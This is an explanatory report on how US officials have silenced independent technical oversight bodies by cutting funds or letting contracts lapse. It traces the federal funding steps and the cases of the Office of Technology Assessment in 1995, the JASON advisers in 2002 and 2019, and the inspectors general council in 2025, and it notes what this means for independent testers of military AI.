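# Defunding and contract termination as means of silencing independent technical oversight

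## How money reaches an oversight body and where it can be stopped

An oversight body examines a government's or a company's technical work and reports on it without answering to the people it examines. Some advise, some audit, and some test equipment or software. In the United States, most public oversight bodies depend on federal money, which reaches them through a series of decisions by Congress, the White House budget office and the departments that buy their work. Whoever controls one of those decisions can stop the work without removing the members, repealing the founding law or rebutting any findings.

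American officials have used funding cuts or contract terminations to silence independent technical oversight several times since 1995. This now matters for artificial intelligence too, because an independent tester of military AI needs government money and permission to see classified information, and both may come from the department whose systems it tests.

### Dismissal and defunding

Firing overseers is the more familiar way to get rid of them. On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed a large group of inspectors general, who audit and investigate federal departments from the inside. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 18 of them. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), brought by three watchdog groups,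 counts 17. They were dismissed in a two-sentence email about "changing priorities", according to *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit that eight of them brought. Federal law requires the president to send both houses of Congress written, case-specific reasons 30 days before such a removal. Trump sent none, and within four days Grassley and Durbin (2025), a Republican and a Democratic senator, wrote to demand them. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes concluded that the president had almost certainly broken the law. She still refused to reinstate anyone, because he could send the notice and fire them again a month later.

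Firing an inspector general draws attention, but the office keeps its staff, budget and open investigations, and a deputy normally takes over as acting head. Defunding leaves the head in place with no staff to do the work and perhaps no website to publish it on. A president must also give Congress a reason for firing an inspector general, while a department can generally decline to sign a new contract without accusing anyone or explaining its decision.

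### Three bodies that lost their money

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 so that its own members could judge new technology without relying on the executive branch's experts. Congress cut off OTA's operating money in 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) points out that Congress never repealed the law that created the agency.

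JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists who have studied technical problems for the Defense Department and other agencies since 1960, often in secret. It works under contract through MITRE, a non-profit company, and the Defense Department let that contract lapse in 2019.

The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) trains the inspectors' staff, runs a shared website for their reports and handles complaints against them. In autumn 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget kept the council from using money it already had, and the council shut for about seven weeks.

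OTA advised a legislature, JASON advises the agencies that order and pay for its studies, and the council supports auditors. None of them has had a regulator's power to forbid a department to buy a weapon or to take a product off the market, and their reports worked by persuasion. Their histories are therefore limited evidence about AI evaluators. They show who can stop the money and how fast, but not what a department would do to a tester whose failing grade holds up a system that the department badly wants. The department would presumably have a stronger motive to cut funding in that case, but if the law required a passed test before deployment, cutting off the tester would block the system too.

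### From founding law to released money

Federal funding for an oversight report goes through up to six steps: authorization, appropriation, apportionment, obligation, task order and payment.

An authorization is a law that creates a body or programme and sets out what it may do, but provides no money. Congress passes it and the president signs it, usually after months of public hearings and votes, and the text is public. Repealing an authorization is the most conspicuous way to end a body, and people who want to end one seldom need to do so, though some try. The Congressional Research Service cites press coverage of a House Republican bill of July 2026 that would abolish the inspectors general council. In 2019, JASON had no founding law that could be repealed.

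An appropriation is a law that gives a body legal authority to spend a stated sum. Congress also decides appropriations, normally for one fiscal year at a time. The fiscal year begins on 1 October, so a body funded annually needs a new appropriation every autumn. It has several months' warning of a cut, because the president's budget request, the committee bills and the floor votes are all public.

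The president's budget must show what each inspector general in the executive branch requested next to what the president proposes, along with any comment from the inspector general that the lower figure would "substantially inhibit" the work. Inspectors general in the large departments also have their own appropriation accounts, which makes it hard for a department to move the money elsewhere once Congress has fixed the sum. Those at smaller agencies draw on the agency's account, and the Congressional Research Service considers their money more exposed.

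Appropriations also differ in how long they last. The *Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005), published by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the standard definitions of one-year, multiple-year and no-year authority. One-year money cannot be newly committed after 30 September, so an official can make a cut by waiting until then. No-year money stays available until it is spent. The inspectors general council's fund works this way. Member offices pay in a share of their own appropriations, each year's contributions cover the next year's work, and the balance carries over. This shields the council from a late budget or a government shutdown, but it gave no protection at the next step.

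Apportionment is the release of money to an agency, which OMB decides on the president's behalf. GAO defines an apportionment as dividing the money by period (usually quarters), by activity or project, or by a combination of these. The agency may not commit more than OMB has released, and an official who authorizes more faces discipline and possibly criminal penalties. Congress created this step to keep agencies from spending a year's funds early and then asking for more, but it also applies to no-year money, which needs no further vote. OMB was therefore able to close a council that had at least $27 million in its fund by releasing none of the money.

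OMB must apportion funds in writing and notify the head of the agency at least 20 days before the fiscal year starts, or within 30 days of the appropriation becoming law if that is later. In 2025, according to Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and its fellow plaintiffs, OMB staff told the council on 26 September that it would get no money for the fiscal year starting five days later, on 1 October.

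Until 2022 Congress often depended on whistleblowers to learn that the executive was withholding money, as a federal court recounted in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. OMB* (2025). Congress then required OMB to post every apportionment online within two business days, including the footnotes, which bind the agency. When OMB finally released about $4.3 million to the council in November 2025, a footnote restricted it to salaries, expenses and legally required payments through 30 January 2026. OMB had taken the whole database offline in March 2025, arguing that apportionments are interim decisions and that disclosing them chills candid discussion inside the government. The court rejected the argument, and by December the plaintiffs in the council's case were citing a posted apportionment from November. The posting rule covers only documents that apportion money, so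 a refusal to apportion may leave no document to post.

Impoundment occurs when the executive delays or refuses to spend money that Congress has made available. OMB's treatment of the council fits that description, whether or not a court would find it legal. OMB may hold money in reserve for contingencies, for savings from greater efficiency or changed requirements, or where a law specifically provides for it, and the president must report any reserve to Congress. An older version of the statute also allowed reserves for "other developments", but Congress removed those words in 1974 so that presidents could not use them to withhold money over policy disagreements.

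### From contract to payment

An obligation is a legally binding commitment of government money. For an office inside the government, the usual obligations are salaries and rent. For an outside group, the obligation is a contract. A programme office decides that it wants the work and has the funds, and a contracting officer, who has authority to bind the government, signs the contract. This is the first step in the sequence where the people under review may control whether the money is committed, because the department that runs a weapons programme can also be the one that pays for its review.

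Signed contracts appear in public records, though classified ones are mostly left out of the public award records. The Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2024) lists the website USAspending.gov and OMB's budget execution reports among the places where obligations are reported. A contract that is never signed produces no entry, so to learn that a department has dropped a reviewer, an outsider has to notice that an entry is missing.

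A contract can end in two ways that involve no misconduct by the contractor. Non-renewal means letting the contract expire without awarding a successor, as the Pentagon did with JASON. Both sides know the expiry date when they sign, but no general rule requires the department to announce in advance that it won't award another contract, or to explain why. Termination for convenience means ending the contract early. For example, a department might cancel a study in March that was due in September, and pay the costs incurred up to March. The government must give written notice, but the termination can take effect on the day the notice arrives. Contractors can dispute how much they are owed, but they seldom succeed in challenging the decision to terminate.

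Groups that carry out many separate studies often work under an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract. The contract fixes the general terms, and agencies then order work through task orders, each with its own question, price and funds. JASON's Pentagon contract was an IDIQ, and other agencies could order studies through it. The ordering agency decides whether to place an order, and the government has to buy only a stated minimum, which can be very small. A group can therefore hold a valid contract and have no work, and it is owed no notice because nothing has been cancelled. Federal procurement data includes unclassified orders above a small threshold, but not studies that an agency considered and never ordered.

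Having several customers protects a group like JASON if one of them loses interest. But every customer orders through a contract held by one department, so losing that contract could cut off work from all of them.

Payment is the last step, and withholding it is a poor way to stop a study because by then the contractor has done the work and the government owes a debt. The paying agency decides whether an invoice is in order, and federal law generally gives it 30 days to pay before interest starts to run. Slow payment can still hurt a small non-profit with a payroll to meet. Spending totals become public, though the handling of a single invoice usually does not.

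A funding cutoff comes with less warning and publicity the later it happens in this sequence. Congress must act publicly to defund a body through appropriations. One White House office can withhold the money at apportionment, and a handful of department officials can stop it at the contract or task order stage by taking no action. An evaluator of military AI working under a Pentagon contract could lose its funding at any of these points, and the department it evaluates controls the least visible ones.

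Officials can also shrink an office while keeping it open, by cutting its budget, laying off staff or leaving posts empty. This method is slower and can work at more than one step. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group critical of the Trump administration, puts staff losses at about 12% across the inspectors general's offices and up to 30% in at least one.

| Way of cutting | Step used | Who acts | Warning time | What survives on paper |
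|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting no money (OTA, 1995) | Appropriation | Congress | Months, in public | The founding law |
| Letting a contract lapse (JASON, 2019) | Obligation | The department that holds the contract | Expiry date known from the start; no general duty to announce that nothing will follow | The group and its membership |
| Holding back available money (inspectors general council, 2025) | Apportionment | OMB | 20 days before the fiscal year by law; under a week in practice | The founding law, the members' posts and the money itself |
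| Shrinking an office | Appropriation or obligation | Department heads, sometimes Congress or OMB | Usually 60 days for staff facing layoff; none for posts left empty | The office, its head and its legal duties |

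## Voting no money while the law stays in force: the Office of Technology Assessment, 1995

Congress publicly debated OTA's funding for most of 1995, so the record shows who wanted to close the office, what reasons they gave and how close it came to surviving.

### What Congress closed

The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 required OTA to tell Congress early about the likely benefits and harms of new technologies. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, complained in the House debate that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive's experts. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*, traces the idea of technology assessment partly to environmental concerns, but concludes that the wish for advice independent of the executive was the main reason for creating the office.

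A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party within each chamber, governed OTA. The director sat on the board without a vote. Only the board, a committee chair, or the director in consultation with the board could start a study. OTA's analysts set out policy options and their likely consequences without recommending one.

The act required executive agencies to supply information when OTA asked for it and let the board subpoena witnesses and documents, according to the Congressional Research Service. The act also barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so its staff judged technologies from documents and outside experts' advice. OTA's funding depended on a new appropriation every year.

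OTA produced about 750 publications in just over two decades, a count that includes book-length assessments, background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings. *On the Edge* (1995), an article from the American Institute of Physics' science policy newsletter, puts OTA's fiscal 1995 budget at $21.97 million. The Congressional Research Service gives $21.3 million, and the difference matches the $650,000 that Congress took back during the year.

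Staff figures for OTA run from 143 to about 200 because they count different people. Congress capped OTA at 143 "staff employees" in each annual appropriations law from fiscal 1985 to 1995. Federal budget documents for 1992 to 1994 give between 193 and 210, but these figures are paid work-years and probably include contractors. AIP's figure of 190 employees seems to follow the wider count, as does the "fewer than 200" in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, *New York Times*, 1995), which also gives 130 professionals.

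### From Mack's announcement to the last day

Republicans took control of both chambers in January 1995 after promising to shrink the government, and they started with Congress's own budget. Congressional leaders wanted to cut $200 million from a legislative budget of $2.4 billion. In February *Congressional Quarterly* explained that OTA was likely to go because it had "no large, protective constituency, so it's an easy kill". By March Connie Mack of Florida, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that funds Congress and its agencies, had said he would end OTA's funding in fiscal 1996.

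Mack held a hearing on 26 May. Two Republican senators, Orrin Hatch and Charles Grassley, defended OTA alongside the Democrat Edward Kennedy. AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995) records that Mack praised the office's work but said afterwards that none of the testimony had changed his mind. OTA's director, Roger Herdman, offered to accept a smaller budget. The head of GAO, Congress's auditor, was also willing to accept a proposed 25% cut, asking only for two years to make it, and Mack seemed to agree. OTA got no such agreement, and on 8 June the House subcommittee voted to eliminate it.

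The bill, H.R. 1854, reached the House floor with no money to keep OTA running. The House voted on the terms of debate on 20 June (roll call 392). Vic Fazio of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, then offered an amendment to restore OTA. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who was in line to chair OTA's board, proposed a cheaper substitute that would give OTA $15 million and move it into the Congressional Research Service. The House accepted Houghton's version by 228 to 201.

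The House still had to decide whether to put the amended proposal into the bill, and OTA lost that vote by 213 to 214. Democrats accused Republican leaders of ignoring two of their members who were trying to vote. Two more votes in favour would have reversed the result, and the chamber erupted, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). The next day, 22 June, the leaders of both parties agreed to cancel the vote. The House voted again, in what the Congressional Record (1995) calls a "de novo vote", and approved the $15 million by 220 to 204.

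So OTA's supporters won on the House floor. The Congressional Research Service's history of the office says that the transfer amendment did not pass, but it also quotes a Senate committee report that, like AIP's account, says the House adopted it.

The House vote was not enough to save OTA, because the Senate also had to agree. The Senate Appropriations Committee rejected Houghton's plan, saying that a merger "would substantially harm" the Congressional Research Service, whose methods and management were quite different from OTA's. Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, argued in the Senate debate that no other agency could do OTA's work. A conference committee of both chambers then wrote the final bill. Ron Packard, the House subcommittee's chairman, had said in June that he would fight in conference to shut the office, although his own chamber had just voted to keep it. Members can only accept or reject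 a conference bill whole, so anyone who wanted to save OTA would have had to vote down Congress's entire budget.

The conferees gave OTA $6,115,000 for what the Congressional Record describes as an "orderly shutdown", including severance pay and the disposal of property. The Congressional Research Service puts the closing appropriation at $3.6 million. The larger figure may include unspent money from 1995, since Congress had let OTA carry funds over in some earlier years.

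President Clinton vetoed the bill because he objected to Congress funding itself before funding the rest of the government, a reason unrelated to OTA. Congress passed the same text again as H.R. 2492, which became law in November.

By then OTA had closed, on 30 September, the last day of the fiscal year. Its staff spent the final weeks packing boxes and finishing reports. Herdman expected to publish 60 to 65 reports that year instead of the usual 50 or so. Several large studies were too far from completion to finish in time, including one on protecting against weapons of mass destruction held by terrorists or small states.

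### Savings, duplication, delay and bias

OTA's budget was 0.9% of the legislative budget and about 11% of the $200 million that leaders wanted to save. Closing the office saved money, but Congress did not need that saving to stay within its own spending limit. Fazio pointed out that the House bill was $26 million below its ceiling, which was enough to fund OTA in full. Houghton's plan would have saved about a third of OTA's budget and kept most of the staff.

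Graves and Schuman (2019), in *Fact Sheet*, argue that the new majority closed OTA to gain moral authority for deeper cuts elsewhere. They were writing 24 years later and have campaigned for Congress to rebuild this kind of expertise, but they quote the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, making the same argument at the time. Heritage granted that OTA did good and useful work but said that killing it "will make the job of eliminating other government functions far easier". This is the best-supported explanation of the closure, and it has nothing to do with whether OTA's findings were right.

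Packard and Mack relied most on the charge that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Kunkle found the same charge in the debates before OTA was founded. Other agencies covered the same subjects, but their staff had different skills. Grassley told the Senate that 58% of OTA's staff held doctorates in science, engineering and related fields, while only 4% of GAO's staff had a doctorate of any kind. He added that GAO had relied on OTA for the technical parts of its own studies.

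After OTA closed, requests from Congress to the National Academies, the private bodies that advise the government on science, rose from about 22 in a typical two-year Congress to 59 in 1997–98. GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002. Both facts suggest that OTA had been doing work that other bodies were not. But requests to the National Academies were back at their old level by 2001–02. The Congressional Research Service offers several possible reasons, including tight budgets, reports that did not suit Congress's needs, and a fall in demand. A fall in demand would support OTA's critics.

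The complaint about slow reports was partly true. A full study took 18 months to two years, and Herdman admitted that some came out after Congress had legislated. OTA's staff tried to make up for this by issuing interim reports and testifying, which they did 38 times in 1994. But studies by the National Academies, which critics proposed as a substitute, also took 18 months on average, often after six to nine months of arranging a contract. The delays were therefore a good reason to reform OTA, but not to give its work to the Academies.

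Accusations of bias played a smaller part in the 1995 fight than later accounts suggest. Conservatives had made such accusations before. In 1980 the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that OTA's reports echoed Senator Kennedy's views. But in 1995 Mack responded to the suspicion that he found fault with OTA's work by saying "that is not where I am coming from", and Packard told the House that "OTA has done a good job". The fight also crossed party lines. The Republicans Grassley, Hatch and Ted Stevens of Alaska supported the office, while the Democrat Harry Reid was a strong critic.

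### Did the missile-defence reports sink it?

Some have claimed that OTA lost its funding because of its candour about weapons. Its work on missile defence was the closest it came to grading a military system that a president badly wanted. In 1983 President Reagan announced a planned shield against ballistic missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which opponents called Star Wars. The following year OTA published a sceptical study by the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became secretary of defense.

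Experts from the programme's office and from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, disputed the study's accuracy. John Gibbons, then OTA's director, asked three analysts to review it, and they praised it and advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage dismissed the reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defence. It also accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the programme and of disclosing highly sensitive information. An evaluator of military AI should expect the same complaints about its accuracy, motives and handling of secrets.

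The reports made enemies. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted". But the evidence that these enemies closed the office is much weaker. OTA's budget kept growing after the attacks and, adjusted for inflation, peaked in fiscal 1992. Heritage's 1984 paper asked for a congressional review of OTA but also praised its quality controls. Curt Weldon, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military research in 1995, defended OTA on the floor.

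Granger Morgan, an engineer who once worked at OTA, wrote in 1995 that the office was small and "got lost in the dust of the political stampede" to cut government. Thirty years later, Morgan told Duffany (2025), in *Bring back the OTA*, that it got into trouble partly because of highly visible work on subjects like Star Wars. Duffany also quotes a *Washington Monthly* article saying that Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker in 1995, "particularly despised" OTA for casting doubt on conservative ideas. This is the journalists' judgement of Gingrich's feelings, and no document or vote supports it.

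The missile-defence reports are at most a plausible contributing cause of OTA's defunding. Revenge for them is still possible. Republicans had not controlled the House in OTA's lifetime until 1995, so its enemies there may have been waiting for the chance, and a politician seeking revenge would have good reason to cite the budget instead.

OTA's lack of allies in Congress probably mattered more. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," Gibbons told Leary. The rules that kept OTA neutral allowed only committee chairs and the board to request studies, so most members had no direct dealings with the office. Many of the chairs were new after the 1994 election, which left few members who would miss it.

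### Why the surviving law did not bring it back

The 1972 act is still in force but provides no money for OTA. The 1995 appropriations law also used the word "abolition" for OTA's closure and provided for the disposal of its records and property, including its computers. To reopen OTA, Congress would have to vote new funds, and the leaders of both chambers would have to appoint a board. The board would then have to choose a director, who would have to hire staff and find offices.

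Congress could revive OTA, as it did the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small body that studies how agencies work. Congress defunded the Conference in the same year as OTA and revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million. Because OTA's law is still in force, its supporters don't have to pass a new one, but they would need a majority in both chambers to fund it each year.

Rush Holt, a physicist and New Jersey Democrat, led the early attempts to revive OTA. His bills of 2001 and 2003 attracted 87 and 65 cosponsors and would have authorized $20 million a year, but even if they had passed, OTA would have needed a separate appropriation. In 2011 and 2014 he instead proposed amendments that would each have appropriated $2.5 million. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, proposed the same amount in 2016 and lost 179 to 223. Both had to find the money elsewhere in the same small spending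 bill, and they proposed taking it from funds for the Capitol complex and the House's historic buildings.

The 2019 attempt went furthest. A bipartisan House committee on modernizing Congress unanimously recommended reviving OTA, and House appropriators put $6 million for it into their bill for fiscal 2020. The Senate included no money for OTA in its version and instead praised GAO's new technology unit. The final law left OTA out. In September 2019 Takano also introduced a bill to modernize the office and rename it the Congressional Office of Technology. According to Duffany, it had 51 cosponsors, one of them a Republican. The next version had 31 and the one after that 11, all of them Democrats.

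In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked appropriators to give OTA $6 million for fiscal 2026, less than a fifth of its last full-year budget after adjusting for inflation, but the request failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) does not list OTA among the bodies funded by the legislative spending bill. None of the 18 amendments that the House Appropriations Committee considered in May 2026 for fiscal 2027 concerned OTA. Negotiators released a compromise bill for fiscal 2027 on 8 December 2026. *Appropriators Offer Much Stronger Leg Branch Bill in CR* (Nehls, 2026), a rundown of the bill, mentions large increases for congressional staff and nothing for OTA. Democrats, who have supplied nearly all the recent support for OTA, take over the House Appropriations Committee in January 2027.

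### How far GAO has replaced it

GAO began assessing technologies in 2002, when Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial. The first report dealt with using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. GAO had published only 16 assessments by April 2020, with none between 2006 and 2009 and none from 2012 to 2014. In 2019, at Congress's urging, it set up a team for Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140, close to OTA's old ceiling. By September 2025 GAO counted "close to 40" assessments since 2019.

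That makes a little over 50 assessments in 23 years, about as many reports as OTA produced in 1994 alone. The comparison is rough because OTA's yearly figure may include shorter papers, while GAO's count leaves out its two-page briefings and its advice to congressional staff. GAO's output has grown, though, from less than one assessment a year before 2019 to about six.

GAO considers this enough. Its chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told Duffany that the team can "meet almost any congressional S&T need". The National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit group that reviewed the question for Congress in 2019, also recommended building up GAO and the Congressional Research Service. It did not examine whether to revive OTA because, as panel member Michael McCord explained, Congress had chosen not to do so for about 25 years. That reason concerns political support rather than the quality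 of GAO's work.

Daniel Schuman, who co-wrote the 2019 fact sheet and runs a group that works to strengthen Congress, calls the present state of technology assessment there "poor". The American Action Forum, a think tank, complained in a review that GAO's reports contain few policy options and that GAO lacks OTA's in-house expertise, though it thought more money and direction from Congress could fix both. Thomas is defending GAO's own team and Schuman has long argued for a separate office, so neither is neutral. On the evidence, GAO now does a good part of what OTA did on paper, but it has no equivalent of the board through which members of both parties directed OTA's studies and could vouch for them.

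GAO's team also shares a budget with thousands of auditors whose work angers the White House. When House appropriators proposed halving GAO's funding in 2025, its head, Gene Dodaro, warned that the agency would have to curtail its science and technology work. Schuman wants technology assessment to have its own line in the appropriations bill, which would separate it from disputes over GAO's other work, but having its own line made OTA easy to cut in 1995.

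## Letting a contract lapse: the JASON science advisers, 2002 to 2026

The Defense Department dropped JASON much more quietly than Congress closed OTA. In March 2019, three days before the contract ran out, it sent a one-page letter to MITRE, which manages the group. The public found out twelve days after the letter, when a congressman raised the matter at a hearing.

### How JASON works

JASON grew out of a summer that a group of physicists spent working on Cold War military problems with Pentagon money. It now has about 70 members, who do much of their work in a summer session in La Jolla, California. A steering committee chooses new members, according to the archival database SNAC's entry *JASON Defense Advisory Group*. In Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002), Roy Schwitters, a physicist and member since 1995, explained that candidates need a distinguished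 research record and must be able to get a security clearance.

Because JASON picks its own members, agencies cannot fill it with people who agree with them. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts JASON with the Defense Business Board, a Pentagon panel to which it says the first Trump administration appointed political allies. But self-selection also means that JASON's members can keep recruiting people like themselves.

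An agency that wants a study sets the question, pays for the work and owns the report. In 1995, JASON concluded that the United States could keep its nuclear weapons effective under a treaty banning test explosions. Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* credits that conclusion with helping to bring the treaty about. JASON's 2017 report for the Pentagon, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*, warned that deep neural networks were hard to verify and debug. The report reviewed AI research and did not test any particular system.

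JASON's independence protects what its members conclude, but the agencies that pay for its reports can keep them from the public. Agencies classify many of the reports and sometimes withhold unclassified ones. The Department of Agriculture refused to release a 2016 study of how to evaluate crop production, and its lawyers argued that the report was part of the department's internal deliberations.

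MITRE arranges the members' travel, hosts at least four meetings a year, handles clearances and maintains a secure facility for classified work, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026). SNAC dates MITRE's role to 1983, but Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019) dates it to 2002.

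These services cost far more than any single study. Federal Compass' *Defense Award*, a contract-tracking page, lists the orders placed under JASON's 2021 contract. One order, apparently for management, accounts for $30.7 million of the $46 million committed. Six of the study orders from June 2022 were for about $205,000 each. HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026) values the latest management order at up to $7.0 million for one year, enough to pay for about 34 studies at that price. Whoever pays for management therefore has more power over JASON's survival than any agency that orders a study.

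### The 2002 dispute over membership

For its first 42 years, JASON's main sponsor was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. A sponsor is the government office that holds the contract and supports the group's access to classified information. In late 2001, DARPA insisted that JASON admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON's members decided that the three fell short of the group's standards and refused to admit them, and DARPA then cancelled the contract.

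A DARPA spokesperson gave a different reason, saying that JASON had too many physicists and had failed to adjust to the post-Cold War world. "That's nonsense," Schwitters told Physics Today, pointing to the biologists, chemists, computer scientists and engineers JASON had recruited. Several members thought DARPA wanted some control over the group's agenda. DARPA declined to discuss the membership dispute, so the account of its demand comes from JASON's side. Both explanations could be true, because DARPA could have asked for the same three people to broaden JASON's expertise and to gain influence over it.

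DARPA's money was less than half of what JASON stood to lose, because other agencies also paid the group through the defence contract. JASON received about $1.5 million a year from the Defense Department and $2.25 million from the Department of Energy and other agencies, according to the Nautilus Institute, a security think tank. Steven Koonin, JASON's chair, said that a new contract mattered partly because it would let the other agencies fund the group this way again.

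Rush Holt, a congressman then trying to revive OTA, wrote to the House defence committees on 27 March 2002 asking them to fund JASON. He argued that letting DARPA select members would compromise the objectivity of the group's advice. JASON survived by appealing to the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate, which supervised its sponsor, DARPA. In June it signed a contract with the directorate and kept the right to choose its members. The directorate's successor dropped JASON in 2019.

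### March and April 2019

JASON's next crisis began with the routine replacement of its five-year contract, which was due to expire on 31 March 2019. In November 2018 Pentagon officials began arranging a successor with essentially the same structure. They asked for bids and planned to announce the winner in mid-March, according to an unnamed official quoted in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019). Mid-March passed without an announcement.

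On 28 March 2019, a Pentagon contracting officer signed a letter to MITRE cancelling the solicitation, or formal request for bids (Hilton, 2019, *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011*). The letter did not change the existing contract. Hilton explained that the research and engineering office had expected to need several studies but now needed only one, so a new open-ended contract "does not make economic sense at this time".

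Hilton offered MITRE one study, on electronic warfare, to take place in the Washington area. The order would include any management the study required. Hilton would neither extend the existing management order nor issue a new one. JASON could still hold its spring meeting, though Hilton acknowledged that the decision would affect the meeting's agenda and purpose.

The letter came with an amendment that would give the Pentagon more time to place orders under the old contract. The amendment needed MITRE's agreement and seems never to have taken effect, because a Pentagon spokeswoman later confirmed that the contract had expired at the end of March. The management order still had a month to run.

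At a hearing on 9 April, Jim Cooper, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on nuclear forces, asked Lisa Gordon-Hagerty whether she knew that the Pentagon had "summarily terminated" JASON's contract. Gordon-Hagerty ran the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. She said she knew that the Pentagon had taken some action and that she had asked her staff to find out more. The NNSA was one of JASON's main customers and had several studies planned or under way.

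MITRE told Defense One that it was ending its support for JASON "as instructed by the letter". Hilton had not explicitly told MITRE to do this, but it could hardly keep running the group after April without a management order to pay for it.

### Why other agencies lost access too

The lapsed contract was JASON's IDIQ, the open-ended contract through which other agencies ordered studies, about 15 a year according to Defense One. Those agencies included the CIA, the Census Bureau, the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. In March 2019 the National Science Foundation had also approached JASON about whether foreign researchers on its grants posed security risks.

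The Pentagon offered to replace this arrangement with a contract for a single study, which other agencies could not use to order studies of their own. Each agency would have had to negotiate its own contract with MITRE and pay to maintain JASON's staff and secure rooms. A person familiar with the programme told Defense One that JASON could not run on a single study, because it was set up to produce 10 to 15 a year.

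Hilton's economic argument was based only on the needs of the research and engineering office. That office wanted one study, so a contract built for 15 may well have looked wasteful to it. But other government agencies were still ordering the other studies, and nobody had consulted them.

### The Pentagon's reasons and its critics

Pentagon spokeswoman Heather Babb correctly told Defense One that the department "has not terminated its contract" for JASON studies. She then clarified that the research and engineering office would have no contract supporting JASON after the management order expired on 30 April. In a statement to Defense News, she repeated that the office's requirements had changed and said the department remained committed to independent technical advice.

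Cost is a weak explanation for the decision. That year the Pentagon requested $104 billion for research and engineering, $9 billion more than the year before, while JASON cost a few million. The claim about changed needs is harder to test. In November officials had planned for several studies, but by the end of March they wanted only one, and they never explained what had changed. Aftergood reported that the office would not discuss the matter "in any way whatsoever".

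Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at FAS, saw a wider trend of agencies limiting independent scientific advice. The Navy had recently closed its research advisory committee. He also speculated to Physics World that JASON's disagreements with government policy had played a part, though the magazine reports no study that might have caused offence. FAS later identified Mike Griffin, then under secretary for research and engineering, as the official who refused to renew the sponsorship, but gave no reason for his refusal.

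Others doubted that JASON mattered so much. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official, called it "problematic" to cut off the government's access to such expertise, but wanted to know who had commissioned JASON's studies and whether policymakers had found them useful. A former intelligence official, who had come across only one JASON study in more than a decade, told Defense News that it "didn't really represent reality" and warned against seeing a plot in the Pentagon's decision.

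The Pentagon let the contract lapse rather than terminating it, and nobody has established the motive. Even the official who explained the contract to Aftergood did not know why the department had cancelled the bidding. Retaliation remains possible, but the offer of another study is some evidence against it. JASON's defenders had a specific demand from DARPA to oppose in 2002, whereas in 2019 they had only a statement that an office needed fewer studies.

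### The rescue

On 25 April 2019, five days before the management order was due to expire, the NNSA published a notice that it intended to hire MITRE to run JASON until the end of January 2020. An agency spokesman told Defense News that the NNSA "cannot afford a contractual gap", but a gap of about five weeks followed. On 6 June the agency awarded MITRE an eight-month, $5 million contract for three studies, on cyber security, the detection of high-altitude nuclear explosions and the ageing of the plutonium cores in nuclear weapons.

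Trade publications disagree about how broad the rescue contract was. Defense News reported in April that the NNSA's contract would copy the Pentagon's open-ended one, but ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019) says that only the NNSA could use it. Contract records partly support both accounts. Federal Compass' *Energy Award* lists the contract as open-ended but shows only three orders. JASON did study research security for the National Science Foundation in 2019, so at least one other agency found a way to use the group.

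The NNSA had meant its contract to last eight months, but extended it while the Pentagon worked to restore its own. By March 2021 the NNSA had committed $12 million. JASON survived because one of its customers had its own budget, needed the group's work on nuclear weapons and could award a contract within weeks. The Census Bureau would have had a much weaker case for paying to keep a secure facility open.

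### Section 222 and its gap

On 3 May 2019, members of Congress from both parties and both chambers wrote to the acting secretary of defense to ask for a permanent home for JASON. They suggested the Pentagon's research office, its acquisition office or the NNSA. Aftergood (2019), in *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs*, argued that forcing an indifferent sponsor to keep the group would be pointless.

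Congress used section 222 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020 to move JASON to a different office. The section, *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (2019), required the secretary of defense to seek JASON's advice "on an ongoing basis". It gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 120 days to seek an arrangement with the group. Other national security agencies had to be able to order studies under that arrangement, and each had to pay the full cost of its study plus a share of the overhead.

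Section 222 requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of a planned termination, send them a report, and then wait 180 days before ending the arrangement. The report must list the previous four years' studies, state what JASON costs, assess the damage that termination would do, and identify where the Pentagon could get comparable advice and at what price.

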